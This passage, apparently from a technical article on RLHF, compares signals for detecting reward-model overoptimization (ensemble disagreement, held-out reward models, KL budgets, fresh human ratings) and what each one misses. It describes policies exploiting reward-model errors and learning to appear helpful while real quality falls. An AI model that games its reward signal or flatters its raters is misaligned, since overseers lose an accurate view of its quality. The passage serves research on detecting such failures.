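| Rising disagreement in the ensemble | Individual errors on the policy's new responses | Errors that all members share |
| Falling score from a held-out reward model | Errors specific to the reward models used in training | Errors that the held-out model also makes |
| Reaching a fixed KL budget | A large overall change in the policy | Large errors that the policy can exploit at low divergence |
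| Falling ratings in fresh human labels | Errors that annotators notice | Rare failures, and answers that only look good |

A single label can cause an error that doesn't show up as disagreement between ensemble members. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first two responses but only one of the first and third. The third response wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly then gives it an infinitely higher reward than the first. Every ensemble member trained on the same data would learn this error, and the policy would converge on a response with a true reward of 0.

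A fall in a held-out reward model's score is stronger evidence that the policy is getting worse than a continued rise is that it is improving, because a held-out model trained on the same comparisons may have the same flaws as the ensemble. The score of the highest-scoring checkpoint also tends to overstate its quality. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.09 too high on average.

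A KL budget doesn't measure reward model error, and a budget that suits one method may not suit another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a budget taken from best-of-n experiments could stop PPO much too early.

Human labels come closest to the true reward, but Moskovitz and colleagues describe periodic human evaluation as simple but expensive. Developers need about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint for a fall in win rate from 60 to 57 per cent to be twice as large as its standard error. A sample of 1,000 ratings would often miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses. Gao and colleagues also point out that labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A policy that gets better at appearing helpful could therefore keep improving its ratings after its real quality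 has begun to fall.
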